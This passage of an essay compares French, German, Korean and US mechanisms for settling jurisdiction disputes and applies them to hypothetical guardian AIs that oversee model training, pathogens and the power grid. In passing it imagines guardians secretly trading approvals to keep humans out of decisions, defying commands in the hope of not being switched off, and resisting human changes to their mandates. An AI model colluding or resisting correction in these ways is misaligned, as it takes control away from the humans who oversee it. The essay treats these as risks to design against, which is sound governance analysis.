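The automated laboratory could produce a Rosay case. Suppose both guardians accept responsibility for their share of the DNA order. The pathogen guardian finds the sequences harmless and says any danger lies in what the model plans to do with them. The training guardian finds the plan harmless as written and says any danger lies in the sequences. Both clear the order, so the laboratory fills it. An arbiter that could only decide which guardian was responsible would have nothing to rule on, because both had accepted their share.

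A similar exception for guardians would have to be as narrow as the French one, or the arbiter would soon be deciding the merits of every case. The French law applies only when final decisions about the same object contradict each other and so deny a person something they were entitled to. For guardians, the equivalent of that denial might be a danger that each of two guardians has left to the other. The French power compares judgments that courts have already given, but an arbiter of guardians would need to see the two clearances before the laboratory acted on them.

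### Germany and South Korea

The Tribunal decides which court hears a lawsuit. The constitutional courts of Germany and South Korea settle disputes between public bodies about their own powers, which is closer to the guardians' problem.

In a German *Organstreit*, a dispute between organs of the state, the applicant can be the president, either chamber of parliament, the federal government, or a part of one of these with its own rights, such as a parliamentary group. The applicant must claim within six months that another organ has violated or directly threatened its constitutional rights. If the Federal Constitutional Court agrees, it declares that the act or omission broke the constitution, but it does not normally annul the act or order anyone to do anything. These cases make up well under one per cent of the court's docket, which consists almost entirely of complaints from individuals.

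A 1994 decision is probably the closest any of these courts has come to ruling only on who may decide a matter of life and death. Parliamentary groups had challenged the government for sending forces on missions abroad. The court held that the government needs parliament's consent before it deploys armed forces, and left parliament to judge whether a given mission was wise. No article of the constitution explicitly stated this requirement, so the court had done much to draw the boundary it was enforcing.

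South Korea's procedure is open to more applicants and allows stronger remedies. National bodies and local governments can bring competence disputes against one another, usually within 60 days of learning of the act they object to. The Constitutional Court decides who holds the power and how far it extends. It may also annul the act or declare it void. If the complaint is about a failure to act, the losing body must do what the ruling requires. The court has received somewhat more than a hundred such cases since it opened in 1988.

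The Korean court does not always use these remedies. In 2009 it held that the National Assembly had infringed opposition members' right to deliberate and vote when it passed a set of media laws, but it refused to declare the laws void. Such a result is tolerable for a legislature, which can pass the laws again properly or repeal them. If an arbiter found that the training guardian had cut the hospitals' power without authority but ordered no remedy, the finding would be of little use to the patients.

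Neither procedure deals well with gaps, where no body wants to take a case. An applicant has to complain that someone has taken or damaged one of its powers, and a body that doesn't want the case has no such complaint. The French rule that turns a second refusal into a referral is the better model for gaps.

### Who decides what the arbiter may decide

Every boundary court soon faces a party that denies its authority over the dispute. If the objection alone could stop the case, every party that expected to lose would raise it. If another body had to rule on the objection first, the parties could dispute that body's authority too, and Hobbes's regress would begin again. So nearly all such courts have the power to rule on the extent of their own powers, which lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*.

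The Tribunal des conflits routinely rules on its own competence. It can resolve a gap only if both court systems have refused the same dispute, with the same parties, legal basis and demand. In a 1989 case, an ordinary court had declined because it thought the matter belonged to a specialised judge for compulsory purchases. That judge is also part of the ordinary system, so the Tribunal held that the ordinary system as a whole had not declined and that there was no gap to resolve. To reach that answer, it had to rule on its own competence.

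The power sounds more alarming than it is because the German word for it has two uses. Nineteenth-century jurists applied the word to a state that can set the limits of its own powers, which is close to a definition of sovereignty. A court that decides whether a case falls within limits set by someone else has much less power. It can decide wrongly, but others can recognise the mistake, as they can with Hart's scorer.

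Mistakes of this kind can accumulate. In 1995 South Korea's Constitutional Court read the statutory list of bodies that may bring competence disputes as complete, which excluded individual members of the National Assembly. Two years later it decided that the list only gave examples, and allowed members to bring disputes. The second reading may well have been right, but it let the court hear more cases without any amendment to the statute.

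The United Nations model law on commercial arbitration offers a useful compromise. Private arbitrators rule first on their own jurisdiction, and a party that disagrees with a preliminary ruling has 30 days to take the question to a court. The arbitrators can continue the case in the meantime. An arbiter of guardians could likewise rule first on its own mandate, subject to review. A human panel might be able to cancel a ruling that exceeded the arbiter's powers, but not to replace the arbiter's choice of guardian with its own.

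### A specification for the arbiter

Taken together, these courts suggest an arbiter of guardians with five features.

1. It waits for a case. A guardian can bring one, and so can anybody who has received orders that they cannot all obey. A guardian that wants to decline a case which another guardian has already declined must refer it to the arbiter instead.
2. It answers from a closed list. In an overlap it names one of the guardians that claimed the act in dispute, and in a gap one of those that declined it. Its only other answer is that there is no boundary dispute within its mandate.
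3. It commands no equipment. It cannot stop a model, cut a power line or open a laboratory, and it has no robots or money.
4. It gives reasons. These may cite the wording of the mandates and the facts of the event, but not what a guardian is likely to order if it wins.
5. Its members come in equal numbers from each guardian's field. No guardian, and no organisation that runs one, can appoint, pay, retrain or remove them.

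The last requirement is stricter than any in the three countries. The French judges who police the boundary between court systems come from those same systems. Each chamber of the German parliament elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges, although both chambers can be parties before it. South Korea's president and National Assembly each select three of the nine constitutional judges, and in 2025 the court ruled on a dispute over the appointment of one of its own members. To the extent that these arrangements work, they do so because judges usually stop acting for whoever chose them once they are secure in office. Nobody knows whether an AI arbiter trained by one guardian's developer would become similarly independent.

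Equal membership is also more awkward with three guardians than with two courts. If the training and pathogen guardians have a dispute, members from the grid field could hold the deciding votes, much like the outside ninth member whom the French working group rejected. Seating only members from the two fields in dispute would avoid this, but their votes could tie.

The ban on commanding equipment is harder to keep than it looks, because engineers will be tempted to make a ruling automatically lock the losing guardian out of its controls. Hamilton's courts were weak because somebody else had to choose to carry out their judgments, and an automatic lock would remove that choice. It would make rulings reliable, but it would also let the arbiter disarm any guardian by ruling against it. A lock on only the disputed act would be safer than one that also suspends the guardian's other powers, though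 the arbiter would still be imposing its ruling on that act by force.

### The data-centre case before the arbiter

The operators have orders both to stop the run and to continue it, so they can bring the case. The arbiter must give authority over the run to either the training guardian or the pathogen guardian, since only those two claim it.

Suppose the training mandate covers "any unlicensed model above a stated size" and the pathogen mandate covers "measures to contain an outbreak". The arbiter might assign the run to the training guardian because the pathogen guardian's mandate lets it order laboratories and hospitals to act but does not let it license models. Virologists could disagree about the treatments without affecting that argument, so the arbiter has kept to its job so far.

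If the operators still refuse to stop, the training and grid guardians will clash over the power line. Because each is acting within its mandate, the arbiter can only answer that there is no boundary dispute.

This approach handles the gap at the laboratory better. Once the training guardian has declined the DNA order, the pathogen guardian must refer it rather than decline it too. But this works only if someone submits the order to the guardians. In France an injured person seeks out a judge, but the laboratory and the model have no reason to seek out a guardian, so the laboratory's equipment would have to submit such orders automatically and hold them until one guardian had accepted responsibility.

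Even in the overlap, where the arbiter does its job properly, the ruling settles more than it appears to. In 1950 the French government was jamming a foreign radio station, Radio-Andorre, and a challenge reached an ordinary court. The prefect objected that the court lacked jurisdiction, and the Tribunal agreed. The jamming was part of the conduct of international relations, which no French court can review, so the administrative courts could not hear the challenge either. The Tribunal did not endorse the jamming, but its ruling ended the challenge. An arbiter that found a dangerous act outside every guardian's mandate would likewise be permitting it. Denying the arbiter that option also has a drawback, because some guardian must then take every declined case that reaches the arbiter, even one that no guardian should have.

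Kelsen had faced the problem as a judge. In the 1920s Austrian law did not let Catholics divorce and remarry, but officials granted thousands of them dispensations to do so, and ordinary courts then annulled many of the new marriages. In 1927 the Austrian Constitutional Court, which included Kelsen, treated this as a dispute over competence and held that the ordinary courts had no authority to review the dispensations. The ruling formally addressed only competence, but its effect was to protect the second marriages, and the court's Catholic opponents understood it that way. A constitutional reform in 1929 removed the sitting judges.

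Guardians would produce this result more often than courts do. When the Tribunal sent Agnès Blanco's claim to the administrative courts, she could still win or lose, because judges in either system hear both sides. The training guardian's order, however, is predictable, and forbidding the arbiter to mention it in its reasons will not stop the arbiter's members from thinking about it. Separating competence from merits therefore depends as much on the guardians as on the arbiter, because it works only if the guardian that wins the dispute might still decide either way.

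France's two court systems use a procedure that could help. When a case in one system turns on a serious question that belongs to the other, the court keeps the case but sends the question to the other system and waits for the answer. According to the Ministère de la Justice, courts have sent these questions directly since 2015 instead of leaving the parties to do it, and the answer can be challenged only by a final appeal on points of law. A judge need not send the question if settled case law already makes the answer clear.

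In the data centre case, the training guardian would keep charge of the run, but it would have to ask the pathogen guardian whether the model's treatments were likely to matter to the outbreak, and accept the answer, before it could order a shutdown. Before trying to cut the line, it would also have to ask the grid guardian which patients would lose power. The training guardian would still weigh the answers against the danger of the model, and it might weigh them badly. But its decision would no longer follow automatically from the arbiter's choice of guardian, and the arbiter would have less reason to choose a guardian in order to get a particular outcome.

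## The view that the people who delegated the powers should decide

On this view, guardians are agents, much like employees or ambassadors, and hold only the powers that somebody has lent them. Two guardians who disagree about whose job something is could ask the people who delegated those powers, as two employees would ask their manager. If those people are still in office, they can explain what they meant by the mandate, whereas a court would have to work it out.

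This view also offers an answer to Hobbes's regress, because the chain of arbiters ends with people who had the authority before any guardian existed. Settling disputes therefore gives them no new power. Unlike a boundary court, they can rewrite a mandate if its boundary turns out to be bad. They can also decide which command prevails when two guardians issue clashing commands within their mandates, because they always had the authority to decide the merits.

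The US government has settled quarrels among its own agencies this way for decades.

### The Attorney General as arbiter

President Carter's *Executive Order 12146* (1979) covers legal disputes that agencies cannot resolve between themselves, including disputes over which of them has jurisdiction. Section 1-401 encourages agencies to submit these disputes to the Attorney General. Under Section 1-402, agencies whose heads the President can dismiss at will must do so before going to court, unless a statute assigns the dispute to someone else.

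The Attorney General has passed this work to the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of lawyers in the Justice Department. The office's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) describes a procedure much like a court's. Each agency writes a detailed memorandum, sees the other side's and can reply to it. The office may also consult other agencies that know the subject. It answers concrete questions about future conduct, gives great weight to its own past opinions, and avoids calling either agency the winner or the loser. According to the judge's opinion in *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, on FindLaw, the office knows of no occasion when it refused an agency's request to resolve such a dispute.

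Some of the office's opinions are competence rulings in the strict sense. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed with another agency, which thought an amendment to the Clean Air Act had only one valid reading. The office concluded that the EPA could lawfully adopt any of three readings, and left the choice to the EPA.

Unlike a court, the office also helps the President pursue his objectives within the law, so when it finds a proposal unlawful, it tries to suggest a lawful alternative. That could be valuable in a dispute between guardians, where a ruling alone might leave a dangerous problem unsolved. But it also means that the arbiter works for somebody who may care about the result. The office once approved harsh methods of interrogation in opinions that it withdrew after they leaked. Mittal (2015) writes that the episode made some people doubt whether the office could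 withstand political pressure.

### Whether the agencies stay independent

Carter's order did not require independent agencies to submit their disputes. The President could dismiss the heads of these agencies only for causes such as neglect of duty. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Office of Legal Counsel would rule on an independent agency's question only if the agency first promised in writing to comply.

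President Trump narrowed that independence in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025). Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on every executive branch employee. Without permission, no employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation or in court. Other sections require independent agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review, let the President's budget office adjust their spending, and place a White House liaison in each agency. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

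Under the 1979 procedure, each agency could argue for its own reading of its powers until the Attorney General ruled. Section 7 lets the superior impose a reading before any dispute arises, and an agency that disagrees has no official way to say so. The equivalent for guardians would be a human authority telling the grid guardian how to read its mandate before the training guardian asked to cut the line.

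The Supreme Court removed a larger obstacle to presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 Trump had dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held, six to three, that this protection was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed it in 1935. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President, who must be able to remove them.

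One of the Court's arguments applies fairly directly to guardians. The Court held that officials whom the President cannot control do not become neutral experts, and often become more subservient to Congress. Similarly, a guardian that no longer answers to the people who wrote its mandate might in practice answer to somebody else, such as the company that maintains it.

The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses the decision's majority of selecting historical evidence to fit a foregone conclusion. Slaughter said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", as quoted in FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. On the same day as the decision, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal, citing the Fed's distinct history.

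The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects that members of dozens of similar commissions now serve at the President's pleasure. Section 1-402 of Carter's order makes arbitration compulsory for any agency whose head the President can dismiss at will. If the Service is right, the ruling may require dozens more agencies to accept the Attorney General as arbiter of boundary disputes, even though the section's wording has not changed.

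This does not prove that arbitration by a superior destroys independence. The Attorney General arbitrated for more than forty years while independent agencies kept their protections, and the agencies lost those protections through a dispute about dismissal. But the case shows that an arbiter's ruling matters little once the arbiter's superior can also dismiss the parties, control their budgets and dictate their reading of the law, because a superior with those powers rarely needs to win a boundary dispute.

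The *Slaughter* dissenters and Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, also argued that Congress might never have given the commissions such broad powers if it had known that the President would control them. Similarly, a public that accepted a pathogen guardian with power to close laboratories because no politician could direct it would have good reason to object if a later government gained control of it.

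### The armed services and the Secretary of Defense

The American armed services have a longer record. Like guardians, they are separate bodies that have different fields of work and can do great harm. Since 1947 they have shared a superior below the President.

Congress gave the armed services a common superior, the Secretary of Defense, in the National Security Act of 1947, which also made the Air Force a separate service. James Forrestal, the first Secretary, immediately inherited two boundary disputes. According to *The Key West Agreement*, the main questions were whether the Navy's carrier aircraft could share the Air Force's job of nuclear bombing, and whether the Marine Corps should accept the limits on its size and capabilities that the Army wanted. The drafters had helped cause these disputes, because the 1947 law and its accompanying executive order described the services' functions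 inconsistently.

Forrestal took the service chiefs to Key West, Florida, in March 1948, and to Newport, Rhode Island, that August. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Establishment* recounts, the Air Force received primary responsibility for strategic air warfare and the Navy for control of the seas. Each service also got "collateral" functions, which let it help in another service's primary fields. Blechman, in *Stimson Report 8*, calls the result a weak compromise that gave each service more or less what it wanted and built redundancy into the American military. Forrestal was nominally the chiefs' superior, but the settlement looks more like a bargain they made among themselves at meetings he hosted.

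The quarrels soon resumed. In 1949 Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, cancelled a large new aircraft carrier, and senior naval officers publicly attacked the administration's defence policy in the "Revolt of the Admirals". Amendments to the National Security Act had given Johnson more authority than Forrestal had, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office reports that the Air Force and the Navy were still deeply divided over missions.

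The Army and the Air Force argued about which aircraft each could fly. In 1952 their civilian heads agreed that the Army could fly helicopters of any weight but no aeroplane heavier than 5,000 pounds when empty. In 1966 the Army gave up its larger transport planes, and the Air Force gave up most of its claims to helicopters. A weight limit is a very exact boundary, but this one still left the Army dependent on the Air Force for aeroplanes to attack enemy forces near its own troops.

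Meanwhile the Secretary's authority grew in steps:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1949 | Congress turned the National Military Establishment into a single Department of Defense and strengthened the Secretary's control over the services. |
| 1953 | President Eisenhower's Reorganization Plan No. 6 abolished several boards and gave their work to the Secretary. |
| 1958 | Congress took the service departments out of the chain of command for combat forces, which now ran through the Secretary to unified commanders. |
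| 1986 | The Goldwater-Nichols Act strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the unified commanders, mainly at the services' expense. |

Forrestal started with a small office and three special assistants. By 1997, when Trask and Goldberg published *The Department of Defense, 1947-1997*, the Secretary's office employed more than 2,000 people.

There is good evidence that the disputes made the arbiter more powerful in 1949. As Secretary of the Navy in 1945, Forrestal had commissioned a report that opposed putting the services into a single department. Once he became Secretary of Defense and had to settle their disputes himself, he found that the 1947 Act had not given him enough authority.

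The later steps are harder to attribute to boundary disputes. Trask and Goldberg describe the services as competing for money, weapons, people and missions throughout the period. That constant competition may help to explain why authority kept moving in one direction, but not why it moved in 1953 or 1958. The 1958 reform followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, when Washington was worried about missiles and the speed of command. *The Department of Defense* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 1978) gives the official purpose of the first three reforms as unifying the armed forces through more centralised direction, and settling quarrels was only part of that.

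The demand for central direction also predates the Secretary. The War Department, which ran the Army, proposed a single department in 1944, after the Army and Navy had argued over resources, priorities and command throughout the Second World War. Officials had set up some 75 committees and agencies between the services and departments to coordinate the war effort. So disputes that nobody had clear authority to settle helped create the Secretary's office, but war, money and technology contributed at least as much to its later growth.

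Despite this new authority, no Secretary has replaced the 1948 settlement. Congress ordered a review of the services' roles in 2008, and *Military Roles and Missions* (Kurtz, 2009) reports that the result fell short of what Congress expected. In January 2025, Defense One's *It's time for a new Key West agreement* called for a new division of missions and said the original was still in place. A superior can become much stronger and still leave a bad boundary alone, perhaps because redrawing it would mean fighting every subordinate at once.

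### What disagreement is good for

If a manager settles every quarrel quickly, subordinates may stop quarrelling and the manager may learn less from them. Farber and O'Connell (2017), in *Agencies as adversaries*, argue that conflict between agencies can improve decisions and make government more legitimate, and that scholars too often treat it as a fault to repair.

One of their examples is the locked iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted to force Apple to break into it. Defence officials worried that others could use the same technique against the United States, and the State Department worried that China or Egypt could use it against their own citizens. Without other agencies to argue with, the FBI would have had little reason to raise either concern.

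A chain of command settles conflicts by a simple rule, which Farber and O'Connell phrase as "the principal wins". It is fast, and everybody knows whom to blame. The drawback is that a decision-maker who hears few perspectives can develop tunnel vision. A human authority over guardian AIs would therefore want to hear their disagreements without having to make every decision for them.

The Obama administration's rules on drone strikes were one attempt to have the person who delegated the powers settle disputes. If the leaders and top lawyers of the relevant departments agreed that a strike was lawful and appropriate, the Pentagon or the CIA could go ahead. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American citizen, the President had to decide.

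The same rule would help with the gap at the automated laboratory. The laboratory would fill a DNA order only if both the training guardian and the pathogen guardian approved it. If either objected, or said the order was outside its remit, the order would go to the humans, so a guardian could no longer let a dangerous order through by declining to review it. But a guardian that wanted to keep humans out could do so by agreeing with the other, and the two could secretly trade approvals across many cases.

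Even when a superior hears about a dispute and decides it, subordinates may not comply. Obama wanted to release detainees from the prison at Guantánamo Bay, and usually sided with the State Department, which found countries willing to take them. But Congress required the Secretary of Defense to certify that each release met strict security conditions. According to a former State Department official whom Farber and O'Connell cite, Pentagon officials would offer no counterargument at meetings, "but then nothing would happen". Obama's frustration with the delays reportedly contributed to the dismissal of Chuck Hagel, his Secretary of Defense.

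The Pentagon could stall partly because it had two superiors who wanted different things. Guardians could easily end up in the same position if several governments created them, or if a legislature wrote their mandates and a president gave the daily orders. A guardian could then choose which superior to obey, and the people who delegated the powers would need an arbiter of their own.

Legal scholars disagree about how much control a superior keeps when a power is delegated to a subordinate. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued that when Congress gives a power to an ordinary executive agency without mentioning the President, the President can still direct how the agency uses it. Kevin Stack replied that the President can do this only if Congress says so, and that the power to dismiss an official is different from the power to give that official orders. Dismissing an official is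 harder for a President than giving an order, so an official may defy an order in the hope of not being dismissed.

That gamble would be safer for a guardian than for a Secretary of Defense, because a deputy can replace a dismissed secretary the same afternoon. If people switched off the pathogen guardian during an outbreak, there might be no replacement ready, so they would be least able to carry out that threat when they most needed the guardian to obey. They would need the power to overrule a single command while leaving the guardian running.

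### A human board for the data-centre case

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25 in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

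Amodei's distinction between doing a task and governing also applies to guardians, though he was not discussing them. Shutting down one unlicensed model is arguably a task, while deciding how far each guardian's power extends is much closer to governing. People who accept the distinction therefore have a reason to want humans to settle boundary disputes, even if they let guardians act alone on ordinary cases.

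Suppose the governments behind the guardians appoint a board of seven people, with somebody always on call. The training and pathogen guardians each send the board a memorandum about the run and reply to the other's, as agencies do before the Office of Legal Counsel. Unlike the boundary court, the board can order something that neither guardian proposed. It might pause the model for an hour while virologists conduct a review, and keep the power line up throughout. It can also deal with the clash between the training and grid guardians, which a court that could rule only on competence would have to turn away.

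A supermajority rule meant to make a guardian board cautious could leave it unable to settle a dispute. The closest existing body may be the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from the US law that protects endangered species. It has seven members, most of them heads of federal agencies, and needs five votes to grant an exemption. A guardian board might likewise require five votes to lift any guardian's prohibition. But suppose only four members want to let the run continue, and only four would let anybody cut the line if the operators refused to stop. Both prohibitions would stand, so the operators could defy the board and keep the model running, and nobody would be allowed to cut the line.

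Even a board with a sensible voting rule may be too slow. The Office of Legal Counsel admits that it often works under severe time constraints, and its lawyers are supposed to say so when they have had too little time. A board that sat in shifts around the clock and took an hour over each dispute could hear 24 a day. That might be enough if guardians usually agree, but not if one outbreak produced a dispute at every laboratory in a country. The model would also be either running or stopped during that hour, so somebody would have to choose which before the board decided.

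The board would also depend on the guardians for its facts, because its members could not sequence the virus themselves or inspect the model's work line by line. Rivalry between the guardians would help with this. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which an overseer looks for problems, from "fire alarms", in which someone with access to the facts and a reason to complain reports them. The training guardian would have a strong reason to tell the board what the pathogen guardian had left out of its memorandum, but it could do so only if it could see the evidence.

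The alarm fails if the guardians make the same mistake, which is more likely if one company trained them all. It also fails if each guardian leaves the watching to the others. Farber and O'Connell cite the political scientist Michael Ting, who found that shirking gets worse when several agencies share the objectives of the legislature that oversees them. Guardians that all aimed to prevent every kind of catastrophe might therefore watch one another less carefully than guardians with narrower aims. Outside experts could check some of the guardians' claims, but Rost warns that human overseers may be unable to follow a system far more capable than they are.

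The hardest problem may be that the board has an interest in the result. In 2011, the year before a presidential election, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration found good scientific evidence that an emergency contraceptive was safe and was ready to let people of all ages buy it without a prescription. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who had the formal right to be involved but knew less about the drug than the agency did, ordered her to refuse, and President Obama backed the Secretary. A federal judge later overturned the decision and found strong signs of bad faith and improper political influence.

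A government might have a much larger stake in a dispute between guardians if it owned the unlicensed model, or if the virus had escaped from one of its laboratories. The board members it appointed would then be deciding whether a guardian could investigate it. Kelsen's objection to making the president the guardian of the constitution applies almost unchanged, because governments are among the bodies that guardians would most need to restrain.

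Some safeguards are fairly simple. Members could step aside when their own government is involved, and any change the board made to a mandate could apply only to later cases, so that nobody could rewrite the rules to win a current dispute. If every government on the board had a stake, nobody would be left to decide, so those cases could go to a boundary court whose members the governments could not remove. The board would still decide the rest. The governments would have to agree to this arrangement before they knew whose laboratory a dispute would involve.

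## The view that guardians should settle disputes without a final judge

Some early American politicians thought that the branches of government could keep to their limits with no judge above them. Each would interpret its own authority, and the others would resist if it claimed too much. For guardians, this would mean having no boundary court or human board above them. The training guardian would decide what its own mandate covers, and the pathogen and grid guardians would refuse to go along when they thought it had overreached.

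If guardians settled disputes without a final judge, there would be no arbiter for a government or company to capture. Hobbes's regress would not start either, because it depends on guardians being unable to settle disputes reliably by agreement, and on this view they can.

### Departmentalism

Departmentalism is the doctrine that each branch of government interprets the constitution for itself in its own work. Former president Thomas Jefferson defended it in a letter to a Virginia judge, *Thomas Jefferson to Spencer Roane* (1819). He wrote that if the Supreme Court alone could explain the Constitution to the other branches, the Constitution would be "a mere thing of wax" in the judges' hands. He thought each branch had an equal right to decide what the Constitution meant in the cases before it, especially where nobody could appeal its decision.

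Jefferson gave three examples from his own time in office. Courts had fined and jailed people under the Sedition Act, which punished criticism of the government, and he pardoned them because he thought the Act unconstitutional. He withheld commissions that the previous president had signed but not delivered, although the judges in *Marbury v. Madison* declared them valid. And he rejected a treaty with Britain without asking the Senate's advice, because he had already made up his mind.

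These examples seem painless because Jefferson only had to refuse something or release somebody, and never had to make another branch carry out his reading. Punishing sedition required Congress to pass the law, a court to convict and a president willing to leave the prisoner in jail, so disagreement between the branches set people free. Disagreement among guardians could instead make people less safe. If stopping a dangerous experiment requires several guardians to act, and one of them thinks the others have no authority over the experiment, it goes ahead.

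President Andrew Jackson relied on the same doctrine in 1832, when he vetoed a bill to renew the national bank's charter, even though the Supreme Court had upheld the bank in 1819. In his message, reprinted as *Andrew Jackson Vetoes the Bank Bill*, he argued that officials swear to support the Constitution as they understand it, so the judges' opinion should influence the President only as far as its reasoning deserves. He added that precedent did not settle the question, since Congress had decided for a bank in 1791 and 1816 and against one in 1811 and 1815. But a veto only blocks a bill, so Jackson could act on his own reading without anyone's cooperation.

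Abraham Lincoln took a more moderate position on the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not sue in federal courts and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. In his *Speech on the Dred Scott Decision* (1857), he did not resist the ruling as it applied to Scott but denied that it had settled the question for the country. He would have given it more weight if the judges had been unanimous and free of apparent partisan bias, and if the ruling had fitted the government's past practice and not relied on false historical claims. He thought a ruling that lacked some of these qualities might still earn acceptance if the court reaffirmed it over the years.

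*Lincoln's First Inaugural Address* (1861) gave the reason for this distinction. A mistaken ruling does limited harm if it binds only the parties and a later court can overrule it. But if a single lawsuit could immediately and permanently fix policy on vital questions, the people would no longer rule themselves.

Lincoln still needed a court to decide the individual case, so his view would keep the arbiter but limit the effect of its rulings on later disputes. A ruling on one unlicensed model would bind the guardians for that run, but the loser could argue the point again at the next data centre until several rulings had gone the same way. This would partly address Brutus's worry about a court whose power grows with each precedent, but the guardians would have to argue the same point many times, during emergencies.

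In an earlier letter, *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to William Torrance* (1815), Jefferson admitted that under his version, branches that interpret the Constitution separately may contradict one another, and that this would be inconvenient. He trusted the good sense of officials and the pressure of public opinion to lead them to agree. Neither would help much in a dispute between AI systems that lasts an hour and that the public has not heard of.

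### Madison's doubts

Madison accepted Jefferson's starting point. In *The Federalist 49* (1788), he wrote that the branches are equals under the Constitution, so none can claim a superior right to settle the boundaries between them. But he doubted Jefferson's proposed remedy for breaches of Virginia's constitution, which was to let any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, call a convention to correct them.

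One problem was that two branches might combine against the third, which would then have no way to call a convention. A strong legislature could block the vote by winning over just over a third of a second branch's members. The same problem would arise if it took two guardians to call in human judges. The training and pathogen guardians could agree to cut the power line, and the grid guardian could not appeal alone.

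Letting a single guardian appeal would fix that but would not answer Madison's more serious objection, that popularity and party would decide such appeals. He expected the legislature to win most of them because its members were numerous and well connected, and because many would be elected to the convention and judge their own conduct. During an outbreak, the pathogen guardian would have the public on its side. The training guardian has fewer natural supporters, because the public sees nothing happen when it succeeds.

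Madison also thought that written limits alone would not hold. A few days later, *Federalist 51* proposed giving each branch the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. Officials would defend their offices out of ambition.

This advice is awkward for designers, who would presumably try hard to build guardians without ambition. A guardian with no interest in its own authority might let another take over part of its work, but one that defended its authority eagerly might also resist when people tried to shrink its mandate. Designers would perhaps need a guardian that objects when another guardian enters its field but gives way when people change the boundary. Nobody has shown that training can reliably produce that combination.

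### Limits that enforce themselves

The political scientist Barry Weingast asked when officials will respect limits that no higher power enforces. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. The simplest version, which *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) also uses, has a ruler and two citizens. The ruler can try to take something from either citizen, and fails only if both resist. A citizen who resists alone ends up worse off than if they had done nothing.

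The citizen whom the ruler leaves alone would rather stay out of it, especially if the ruler offers a share of the gains. Helping makes sense only if the same ruler may come for that citizen next. Suppose that helping costs *c* today, that failing to help would lead to a loss *L* in every later period, and that a citizen values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before. Helping then pays if

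*c* < *dL* / (1 − *d*)

A patient citizen with *d* = 0.9 will help even if helping costs nearly nine times *L*. An impatient citizen with *d* = 0.1 will help only if it costs less than a ninth of *L*.

For guardians, the "ruler" is whichever guardian has exceeded its mandate, and the other two are the citizens. If the training guardian ordered biology laboratories to close, the grid guardian would have to decide whether to help the pathogen guardian resist. Zenzinger's worry about short-sighted people also applies to guardians, since a guardian with a low *d* is short-sighted.

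Besides being patient, the citizens must agree on what counts as a breach. If the ruler takes land and one citizen calls it theft while the other calls it a lawful tax, they will not resist together. Weingast's solution is clear limits that everybody recognises. His later work adds that a lasting constitution must be able to adapt to shocks such as new technology and must keep the stakes of politics low, as Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* that the stakes must be low because powerful groups that feel threatened by whoever holds power are likely to go outside the constitution to protect themselves.

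The American record fits this fairly well. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, find that the US Constitution enforced itself by about 1800 except on slavery. Slavery was the issue with the highest stakes, and Americans could not agree on who was breaking the rules about it. Disputes between guardians will resemble the dispute over slavery more than an ordinary quarrel over taxes in at least one respect, because each guardian may believe that losing means a catastrophe.

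Weingast's later work with Gillian Hadfield also brings back something like an arbiter. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) describes two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer has its own idea of what counts as cheating, which the others cannot see. The seller can withstand a boycott by one buyer but not by both. Since the buyers cannot talk to each other, they need a public source that labels each act as a breach or not, and a known way to resolve any doubt about the label. Each buyer will follow the labels, even when it disagrees with one, if they match its own view often enough to make the boycotts worth their cost.

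This model does not require a police force. Hadfield and Weingast point to medieval Iceland, where an official called the Law Speaker could say what the law was, and to ancient Athens, which had no specialised agency to enforce its law. But, as with Hampton's convention, somebody still has to decide each new case. The grid guardian cannot help restrain a guardian that has overstepped until it knows which one did.

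### Two courts that never settled who was supreme

A dispute between Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice showed that two authorities can both claim final authority and still avoid a crisis. The European Central Bank had bought more than two trillion euros of bonds, mostly government debt, under its Public Sector Purchase Programme. The EU court ruled in 2018 that the bank had acted within its powers. In May 2020 the German court voted seven to one not to follow that judgment, which it called incomprehensible. It held that both the bank and the EU court had exceeded the powers Germany had transferred to the EU. The EU court responded in a press release that it alone could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law.

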